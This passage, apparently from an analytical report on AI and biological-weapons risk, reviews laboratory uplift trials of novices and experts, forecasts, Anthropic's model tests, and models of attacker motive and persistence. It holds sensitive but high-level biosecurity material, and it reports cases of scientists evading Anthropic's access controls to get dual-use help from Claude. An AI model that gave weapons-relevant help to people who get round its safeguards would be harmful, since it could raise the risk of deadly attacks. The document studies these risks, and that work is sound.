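
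### Further, but not always to the end

Because each task had few completions, Hong and colleagues later combined all five in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Unlike the earlier intervals, this one is Bayesian, so there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside it if the model's assumptions are right. On the same assumptions, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

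For the core sequence, the same method gives a ratio of 1.32, even though four people finished with AI and five without it. The method uses results from the tasks where the AI group did better, and treats the difference between four and five as largely chance. This is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but the pooled ratio is too high for the whole sequence if AI helps with the easier tasks and not the hardest. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered beforehand.

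People with AI tended to get further even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so one early lead is counted repeatedly. A better analysis, using only the furthest step each person reached, put the probability that AI helped at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

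This partial progress matters because a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks. Someone who was halfway through when the trial ended might have finished with another two months, or might equally have stayed stuck if the last steps need a skill that AI does not supply. Nobody followed the participants for long enough to find out.

An earlier, smaller study suggested the same. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, a routine task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The AI group would lead by at least that much about one time in four by chance alone. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group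 had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but it describes only one additional success, which would make two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so some of the successes may be due as much to their help as to the model.

Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching people than from counting successes. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could use video and sound, kept telling volunteers to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. The o1 model seemed to avoid that mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers recommend testing AI on tasks that hardly anyone can do without it, so that a gain is easy to see. The risk, as the larger trial shows, is that a task can be so hard that few people manage it even with AI. The researchers also suggest letting people who fail one part go on to the next, which would produce more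 data from the same number of volunteers.

### Reasoning ability and success

At the end of the larger trial, 127 participants took Raven's 2, a nonverbal reasoning test in which people complete patterns of shapes. It resembles parts of an IQ test and uses the same scale. The participants averaged about 115. Hong and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted success at growing cells, the only task after the warm-up with enough successes to analyze in this way.

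In the internet group, participants who scored one standard deviation higher (12 to 13 points in this sample) had 1.95 times the odds of success (95% interval 1.11 to 3.44). If the lower scorer had a 55% chance of success, the higher scorer would have a chance of about 70%. Among participants with AI, the odds ratio was 1.84 (95% interval 0.94 to 3.62).

The second interval includes 1, so the association is statistically significant only in the internet group. But the two estimates are almost the same, so this difference doesn't show that reasoning stops mattering when people have AI. A direct test showed no sign that AI changed the relationship, although with so few people it could have missed a large change. For both groups together, the odds ratio was 1.91, with an interval from 1.24 to 2.94.

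This result bears most directly on the claim that smarter people would be more dangerous, and it gives the claim some support. If only hands-on practice mattered, scores on pattern puzzles should not predict who can keep cells alive. The association is also fairly unlikely to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues examined six characteristics and habits of the participants, which made a chance finding more likely, but the result for both groups together remains significant after a strict correction for this.

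The trial does not prove that raising a person's intelligence would make them better at laboratory work. It randomly assigned access to AI, but not reasoning ability. People who scored high on the reasoning test may also have had better schooling, more patience or more interest in science, any of which could explain their success. Previous biology experience did not predict success, which makes it a less likely explanation, but no participant had much of it. Participants also took the reasoning test after eight weeks in the laboratory, and those who had done badly there may have made less effort on it. Most of those who had dropped out never took it.

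The effect, if real, is also moderate. AI access was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success on the same task, so the models of mid-2025 and an extra standard deviation of reasoning ability appear to have helped about equally. AI did not seem to change the relationship between reasoning ability and success, so the two benefits may add up. If they do, a person with a 55 per cent chance of success would have about an 81 per cent chance with both.

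An extra standard deviation of reasoning ability would add much less to the success rate on a harder project. Too few participants completed the whole core sequence for the trial to test the effect there, but if the same odds ratio applied, the success rate would rise from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. The trial also cannot show what would happen at the levels that advocates of enhancement have in mind, because its participants were mostly above-average students and those levels are 30 or more points higher.

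### Why written scores did not carry over

On written and computer-based tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that AI multiplied novices' odds of a right answer by 4.16. In the laboratory trial, the best estimate is that AI raised the success rate by less than half, and it may not have raised it at all. The obvious explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, which a model cannot pass on in text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because beginners would rather watch a technique than read about it.

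But the pattern across tasks does not fit that explanation well. Growing cells takes careful handling and skill in judging cells by sight, and experts thought it would be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, even though it starts with planning they could do entirely on a computer, where one would expect an AI adviser to help most.

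For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio worked with RAND to read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had begun the physical work with a plan that could have succeeded. The success rate among those 29 was 41 per cent, about twice what the original count implied. Many of the others had received wrong advice.

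The people who got the plan right may have been more able than the rest, so better advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41 per cent. If it had, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have succeeded at this task, or 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. Manual skill would still have mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The reanalysis therefore attributes some of the failures to the models' advice rather than the novices' manual skill, and the advice is easier to improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

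How people used the models may also explain some of the gap. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 per cent of them never uploaded a picture, which could have shown the model things a beginner does not know how to describe. On the cell-growing task, heavier users did not do clearly better than lighter ones. Between the second week and the last, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Benchmarks avoid these difficulties because experts write the questions and include the relevant facts.

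Some newer tests are meant to be closer to daily laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had when it faced a decision and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge, so they seem to have trouble noticing what matters. A novice who cannot supply the hint would be left with the wrong experiment. However, the test has only 20 tasks, and each agent attempted them once.

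OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built the set because tests based on tidy images from published papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary work. The gap between AI's usefulness in the laboratory and elsewhere extends beyond novices. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

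### What forecasters had expected

The results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for completing the core tasks:

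| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. They overestimated how often novices would succeed, both with and without AI. But their two median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, close to the later pooled estimate, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. So the virologists may have been roughly right about the effect of AI, though with only 17 of them, this could easily be chance.

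The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the results. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent; 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, they gave a median of 0.7 per cent. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory would thus roughly double their initial estimate of the risk, which is reasonable if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. However, these are opinions about a rare event, and there is no record to check them against.

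Most forecasters expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11 per cent in 2030. They may have overcorrected after their first mistake. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, and these forecasters had not seen the evidence that newer models avoid some of the errors that held people back in 2025.

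### A snapshot of superseded models

The AI group began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived in the sixth week, too late to help much. Developers have since replaced all of these models with considerably more capable ones. No one appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so how much these models help novices is unknown. The earlier trial provides a baseline for measuring this, but its null result is no longer a good reason for reassurance.

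Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes a 2025 report by Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. This is compatible with the results in Massachusetts, where four novices with AI completed the core sequence, but so did five without it. Novices who succeed with AI may not have succeeded because of it.

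The laboratory conditions were easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to find premises, buy equipment, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study at home or ask a friend, and they had eight weeks and no strong reason to persist. A determined person with a year to spare might do considerably better at the tasks but still fail at the work that the organisers did for the participants.

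Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discussed its lessons in an article for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He suspects that trials may understate what AI can do outside them, because many users are slow to learn how to use a model well and other companies may take months to build useful tools around it. He still thinks the result showed that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

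Righetti thinks the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of talented people, especially those who can manage the operations. This trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Money is a smaller barrier. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars, more than the estimated 0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the 2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a useful guide. Meanwhile, companies would prepare safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them. He accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A trial that finished six months after the release of an open-weight model would be too late.

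## What trained scientists and states stand to gain

The novices in the Massachusetts trial had to learn basic laboratory skills before they could attempt anything harder. A trained biologist already has those skills and may need advice only on the parts of a project outside their specialty. Some researchers therefore expect AI to make trained people dangerous first. Others worry more about novices because there are so many of them. The evidence, mostly from written plans, gives more support to the concern about trained people, but it also suggests that AI is letting more of them work outside their fields.

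### Skill against numbers

People who know a field ask an AI model more precise questions, notice more of its mistakes and have less left to learn. Richard Moulange, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued this in a podcast interview with Wiblin (2026). He thinks AI adds most in the middle of the range of ability, because beginners usually fail even with help and the most capable groups can succeed without it. Wiblin pictured success rising with expertise along an S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle. Where the steep part falls depends on the task. On a task nobody has ever done, perhaps only a state programme is close enough to succeeding for advice to matter, whereas novices may gain most on an easier one.

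Righetti guesses that 20 per cent of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could synthesise a virus, compared with 1 per cent of science and engineering graduates. If AI doubled everyone's odds of success, these rough figures would rise to 33 per cent and about 2 per cent, so the average biologist would gain nearly 14 times as much as the average graduate. But graduates probably outnumber these biologists by more than 14 to 1, in which case most of the people who gained the ability would be graduates.

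That changes if a project has several difficult parts. Suppose an attack required three tasks as hard as this one, and success at each was independent of the others. AI would raise a biologist's chance of completing all three by about 3 percentage points, and a graduate's by less than a thousandth of a point. Graduates would have to outnumber biologists by more than 4,000 to 1 for AI to add as many successes among them. Assuming independence exaggerates the difference, since someone who manages one task has probably learned something useful for the next. Still, each additional difficult task makes skill more important relative to the number of people trying.

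*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) presents a general model of this trade-off. An actor has to get through a series of steps. Powerful actors are more likely to pass each one, but weak actors are far more numerous. An attack would most likely come from a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits everyone most. Making several easy steps easier may therefore change little, while removing a step or easing the hardest one could change a great deal. These results depend on assumptions about how power and success are distributed, so the model is better for showing which factors matter than for predicting who will attack next.

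Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one stage in developing a new agent is vastly harder than the others, and that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could complete it. The stage requires data from the outside world, which he says even a superintelligent AI could not obtain by reasoning alone. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence is enough. But Montague argues for his estimate of the difficulty without measuring it, and his conclusion applies only to new agents capable of global catastrophe. A less ambitious attacker might not need to complete that stage.

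The Effective Altruism Forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes the opposite view, placing most of the risk with poorly resourced actors because many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. This is compatible with Sandberg and Nelson's model, in which weak actors become the main danger once few steps remain, so the two sides disagree largely about how far technology will simplify the task.

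Cassidy Nelson, who co-authored the model, has since complained that AI companies concentrate on the wrong people. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article in which she and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, say the focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". According to Moulange, the focus is on novices because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects, and because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, built its danger thresholds around novices.

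### Biologists with and without Claude

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of trained biologists. It uses two danger thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could significantly help actors such as expert-backed teams make a new weapon with effects far worse than those of Covid-19. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having crossed only the lower threshold, and has judged its Mythos models the same way.

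In the main trial, which Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task with a published solution. Six people had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Claude Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone five times. Graders checked all 33 protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

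The protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. They were also significantly better than those from the internet group. But their average was above the 1.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for a notable result, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with each model had two critical failures. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

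The average number of failures fell by about a third, but the chance of success could have risen by much more. If each of the 18 points in a protocol were equally likely to go wrong, independently of the others, a fall from 6.6 failures to 4.3 would raise the chance of a flawless protocol from about 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 140. The actual chance with Mythos Preview was probably lower, because at least ten of the twelve protocols written with it had four or more failures. Most participants may have been stuck on the same few problems. If so, a model that solved those problems could improve the results suddenly, and the improvement would have been hard to predict from the average.

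The trend across models is also less regular than it looked in January. Moulange told Wiblin that month that Anthropic's trials had shown little uplift for people with doctorates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meaningful uplift from Claude Opus 4, and uplift close to the company's threshold from Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 then did worse than Opus 4.5, with 6.6 critical failures against 5.6. Some of the difference may be because the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Each group also had only ten people, so one new model's result is weak evidence of either progress or a slowdown.

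Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. Five runs are too few to show that the model does better alone, but the biologists evidently added little. This resembles the result for novices on written tests and counts against the idea that training always helps people get more out of a model.

Ten other biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical catastrophe. The graders found no plan that had both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed, and they judged the results similar to those from earlier models. By contrast, when specialists in virology and weapons defence used the model, they usually produced plans that they themselves considered largely feasible. Their median rating of its help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time. The specialists' own knowledge was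 probably the main reason for the difference, which supports the view that people with the most relevant expertise need the least help.

### How much specialists still add

Anthropic tested five teams with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan still had critical gaps. In a separate trial with ten chemists, seven of whom had access to the model, users with more scientific expertise benefited more from it.

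A defensive exercise gave a different result. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the other three biologists' teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. This suggests that the specialists' advantage was small, but it does not show that non-specialists do better, because the same result would happen by chance one time in five if training in plant disease made no difference. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, though Anthropic did not run any teams without AI to check this.

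When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. The graders still could not reliably tell which plans were the specialists', and the best non-specialist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from noticing small technical problems. In one case, they saw that two parts of a solution would interfere with each other, a problem the model had not pointed out.

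These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish general training from specialist knowledge. A model can supply much of the specialist knowledge that a biologist from another field lacks, but the biologist still needs enough general training to ask useful questions and check the answers. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped users most in the subjects they knew least about. One cautioned that this might be an illusion, because people do not recognise errors in subjects they do not know. Independent graders assessed the crop exercises, so illusion is a less likely explanation there.

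If AI does help biologists work outside their own fields, more people could attempt a specialist's work. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs one of 1,000 specialists, and that AI brings one in ten of 50,000 other biologists up to the same level. The number of capable people would rise from 1,000 to 6,000, even if no novice gained anything. Both sides of the dispute over experts and novices tend to overlook biologists from other fields, who outnumber the specialists and already have laboratory skills.

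*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological), written by outside reviewers, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross the higher threshold. But it objects that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of these risks. The reviewers recommend using more experts and giving independent assessors the unpublished data. Their criticism is reasonable, because replacing two or three of so few experts could change the median rating.

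As of mid-2026, no one had published a controlled laboratory trial comparing experts who use AI with experts who don't, and no one appears to have done so since. In a review published in September, Chan and colleagues call for evaluators to report uplift separately for each level of expertise, and to measure planning, physical work and recovery from failure separately. The lack of a trial with experts is a serious gap because AI improves their written plans and they have the manual skill to carry them out. But they may gain little in the laboratory if they already know how to solve most of the problems they meet there. A trial could show how much AI helps experts in the laboratory, but it would need a task that experts often fail, and experts cost more to recruit than students.

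### Design models and the ceiling

Sandbrink expected biological design tools, unlike chatbots, mainly to extend what sophisticated groups could do, because someone still has to build and test the designs. He noted that if designs became good enough to work the first time, the tools would also help people with less skill.

The best evidence of how far AI can help experts comes from simple viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Researchers used AI models to design complete genomes for such viruses, and Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. According to Moulange, the most unusual one differed by about 7 per cent from anything known in nature, and some outperformed natural viruses of the same family.

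Designing a new human pathogen would be a much bigger step, and nobody is known to have done it with AI from start to finish. The viruses that worked were close relatives of known ones, and a virus that infects bacteria does not have to cope with a human immune system or spread among people. Chan and colleagues treat designing a protein, a genome, a working organism and a dangerous organism as separate achievements, because success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The experiment is good evidence that AI can extend what trained scientists can do, but weak evidence about how soon it could do so for human disease.

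General-purpose models can now do some of this design work. In an outside company's test of designing biological sequences, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market for this work. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's judgement suspect that the test understates the model's ability, because they estimate that the people had two to ten times its resources. A user who can describe a goal in ordinary language may soon be able to do this work without knowing how a specialised design tool works, though they would still need a laboratory.

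States are best placed to use a higher ceiling because they can carry out years of testing. Sandbrink thinks better design could also change whether they want biological weapons. The United States left these weapons out of its war plans in the 1960s, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. A government that rejected them as too unpredictable might reconsider if AI made them easier to control. Moulange points out that the US State Department already believes that Russia, Iran and North Korea are pursuing biological weapons.

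AI may also help states with the organisational problems that held back past programmes. Sandbrink expects that if AI agents could do much of the scientific work, a small group could achieve what once required a large institution, and a small group is easier to keep secret. This would be an advantage over cognitive enhancement, since a smarter employee still has to keep the secret. Political leaders could still overrule good advice, including advice from an AI.

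### The five cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) was, as far as the company knew, the first public account by an AI company of people using its models for research that could support biological weapons. It describes five cases, three involving viruses and two involving toxins. The users were working scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its services, and they had got around its access controls. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but one operator was back within days. Anthropic did not name the people, their institutions or their countries.

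Claude's help ranged from clerical work to research. In one case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but safeguards on the stronger models confined the work to weaker ones. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical. In another case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete application for research funding in about an hour. The two projects on toxins went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its safeguards to stop novices from making known weapons, but these users were researchers working on new compounds that might also become medicines.

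These cases do not measure uplift as a trial would, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have done without Claude. Someone who can carry out the research can presumably also write a funding application, so in that case Claude may have saved only a few weeks. Saving time on paperwork helps a weapons programme less than solving a problem that its scientists could not. However, none of the five cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, which might have contributed more.

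The scientists' intent is the main uncertainty. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant to cause harm. It was suspicious of one project partly because a military institute was to do the work, and of another partly because the researcher wanted progress reports to be vague about its subject. Both facts are also compatible with defensive or commercially sensitive research. The scientists may not have known the purpose themselves. Many employees of the Soviet programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

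That they hid their location is weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem, because anyone in a region that Anthropic does not serve has to get around its controls to use Claude for any purpose, including curing a disease. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic sees the five cases as evidence that scientists associated with such states want its models for dual-use research and regularly evade its restrictions to get them. It does not see them as evidence of an imminent biological threat made possible by Claude.

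Two outside experts who read the account before publication were more alarmed. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz's report for *The New York Times*, quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. He wants only trusted researchers to have access to such capable models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the concern that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making harmful pathogens.

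Both descriptions go further than the published evidence. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's investigations of such threats, told Volz that the company did not know whether the research in the military case "was meant to be weaponised". Weber and Monarez may be right, and their experience makes their suspicions worth taking seriously, but outsiders cannot check them while the names and details remain secret. The cases show that trained scientists with institutional support are seeking this kind of help. They are weak evidence of how novices compare, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples, and an unskilled person's failed attempts would be less likely to be chosen.

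## Motive and the probability of an attack

The scientists in Anthropic's five cases had skills and laboratories, but outsiders could not tell whether any of them meant harm. We therefore cannot estimate the probability of an attack from ability alone. If AI made a million more people capable of building a weapon but none of them wanted one, the danger would not rise. To estimate the danger, we need to know how many people are capable, how many of them would try, how long they would keep trying, and how likely a release would be to spread.

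Motive is the hardest of these factors to study, and researchers have often neglected it. In his introduction to a collection on the subject, Jeffrey Bale found it peculiar that writers on unconventional terrorism paid far more attention to materials and technology than to what terrorists want.

### Why so few attackers choose biology

David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that terrorism is rare because most people don't want to do it. Persson and Savulescu's argument requires only a few people who want to kill, but such people have seldom chosen disease as their weapon.

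The best public count comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes 593 events since 1990 in which non-state actors, nearly all with an ideological motive, used, sought or planned to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 22 per cent of the events involved a biological agent, and half of those involved a toxin, which cannot spread from person to person. Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks, 28 were biological. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has used a toxin. Across all weapon types, the attacks are known to have killed 546 people in 35 years.

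*Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) also says that militant groups rarely pursue unconventional weapons, despite policymakers' alarm. McCann (2024) compared people and groups that sought biological weapons between 1990 and 2016 with others that did not, and found that the type of actor and its ideology seemed to best predict who sought them. That fits the view that motive matters as well as ability, although groups with different ideologies also differ in size and money.

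Righetti collected explanations from the literature and interviews with experts. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, which a bomb or an assassination can bring with much less work. A contagious agent may also kill the people they claim to fight for. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread. *Going Viral*, an analysis of what Covid-19 meant for bioterrorism, suggests that the pandemic might encourage groups with apocalyptic goals but discourage groups with narrower goals, because they have supporters to lose.

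These restraints are weaker for some people. Lone actors have fewer allies to protect, and a few ideologies consider the death of most of humanity desirable. Righetti's interviewees named Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the American who mailed bombs for 17 years, as attackers who might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been available to them. Amodei, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), raises the more speculative possibility that advances in biology might let attackers harm only people of particular ancestries, which would remove the fear of killing their own side.

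The small number of past attempts reflects difficulty as well as motive, so it isn't a fixed measure of how many people would like to cause an epidemic. Binder knows of 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in 12 of these they went on to plan a conventional attack. A British couple, for example, gave up on a toxin and turned to a bomb. If people choose simpler weapons because biological ones are hard to make, some may choose differently once AI makes the work easier.

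Public records also miss some attempts. Righetti found about eight reported incidents in the United States this century involving one particular toxin, or roughly one every three years. Some experts he spoke to believed the true figure was more than ten a year. But these people were interested in a poison, which is very different from wanting to cause an epidemic. Interest can also rise and fall. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, though Covid-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

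### Are smarter people less likely to attack?

Amodei's fear depends on the idea that skill and the wish to kill seldom occur in the same person. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes a passage in which he imagines AI giving a "disturbed loner" the ability of a PhD virologist. The usual evidence is that the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people who have the skill do not necessarily want to use it.

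Skill does not create motive, but this doesn't show that skilled people are less dangerous than anyone else. Almost nobody, at any level of education, attacks with biological weapons. To compare the groups, we need a rate for each, and both rates are tiny. If biologists with doctorates made 0.3 attempts per million people a year, 150,000 of them would make one attempt every 22 years on average. A long period without attacks is compatible with that rate and with one a hundred times lower.

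Research on the education of attackers does not settle the matter either. START has records of 541 individuals who used or sought unconventional weapons, including people with purely criminal motives. Their education is known in only 148 cases:

| Highest level of education | People |
|---|---|
| Less than high school | 5 |
| High school | 38 |
| Some undergraduate study | 51 |
| Some postgraduate study | 54 |
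| Unknown | 393 |

Among those whose education is known, 36 per cent had done some postgraduate study. If that share held for all the attackers, they would be an unusually educated group. If none of the 393 whose education is unknown had done any, the share would be 10 per cent. Journalists may well be more likely to mention a suspect's education when it is remarkable, such as a doctorate in chemistry, so the true figure is probably well below 36 per cent. Binder judges that these attackers generally lacked significant chemical or biological skill. Twelve individuals each killed five or more people, 203 in all, and only one of the twelve was known to have an advanced education.

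Even complete education records would reveal little about intelligence, because how long people study also depends on family income and on which universities will admit them, and terrorist organisations may pick graduates for technical jobs. The database contains only people who had already taken an interest in unconventional weapons, so it can't show whether education makes people more or less likely to become interested.

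If able people are less likely to attack, the effect of cognitive enhancement depends on why. It might reduce the number of would-be attackers if intelligence itself makes people less willing to kill, perhaps because they see better ways of getting what they want. But if a doctorate mostly screens out people who are too disturbed or impatient to finish one, a drug that improved memory would not reproduce that screening. An AI adviser would provide neither benefit, because it adds ability without changing the user or putting them through years of training among colleagues.

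If smart people are less likely to want an attack, AI assistance looks more worrying, because more of our present safety then depends on the good character of experts, and that protection weakens when expertise becomes available to everyone. In the earlier example, 800 people in a world of 8 billion want to carry out an attack. If one person in 1,000 has the ability, and ability is unrelated to motive, 0.8 of the 800 would have it on average. If able people were only a tenth as likely to want an attack, the figure would be 0.08. If AI then gave the ability to one person in ten, whatever their motives, 80 of the 800 would have it. That is a hundredfold increase in the first case and a thousandfold increase in the second.

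Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt a biological attack, because they know the option exists and have a better chance of success. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, is the obvious example. One suspect is weak evidence for a tenfold difference, but the reasoning is plausible, and it could hold even if specialists are no more violent in general.

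### How long attackers persist

A person who wants to cause an epidemic also has to stay motivated through months of failed experiments. Righetti estimates that among people who put in at least one month of effort, half give up with each doubling of the time required. About 32 per cent would last three months, 8 per cent would last a year and 4 per cent would last two years. The share still trying after a year could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 per cent.

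Righetti based the curve partly on case studies of 13 plots with unconventional weapons and 14 by lone attackers, mostly with explosives. Many of these plots ended in arrest, and the plotters might otherwise have continued. But someone who loses interest after three weeks rarely appears in any record, so the known plotters look more persistent than would-be attackers in general. As a rough check, he also looked at how soon people abandon diets, online courses and New Year's resolutions. Those curves have a similar shape but are poor evidence about terrorists.

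Because most would-be attackers give up early, the timing of any uplift matters. In a survey that Righetti used, the median forecast gave a science graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of synthesising a virus after three months of work and a 7 per cent chance after twelve. Combined with the survey's forecasts of persistence, these figures imply that people who invest at least a year account for 63 per cent of the expected successes, although very few last that long. An AI model that helped only the most patient attackers would therefore miss most of the people who start, while one that produced results within three to six months could reach many more.

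Righetti gives an example in which ten people are willing to work for one month and two of them would work for three. The chance of success is 10 per cent after one month and 50 per cent after three, so we expect 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8 successes. If AI compresses three months of progress into one, all ten have a 50 per cent chance and we expect five successes. The expected number of successes nearly triples, even though nobody has become more determined or more violent.

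### Multiplying the estimates

Righetti combines these considerations in a model of one kind of attack, in which a lone actor makes a known virus and releases it to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities:

- **Actors:** the number of people in a group who could afford the work.
- **Laboratory success:** the share who could synthesise the virus in good conditions.
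- **Operational success:** the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, including the police.
- **Radicalisation:** the share who would make a serious attempt in a given year.
- **Escalation:** the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.
- **Deaths:** the number killed if it does.

Persistence affects the result by changing the chance of laboratory success. The first five quantities give the annual probability of an epidemic, and multiplying that probability by the sixth gives expected deaths.

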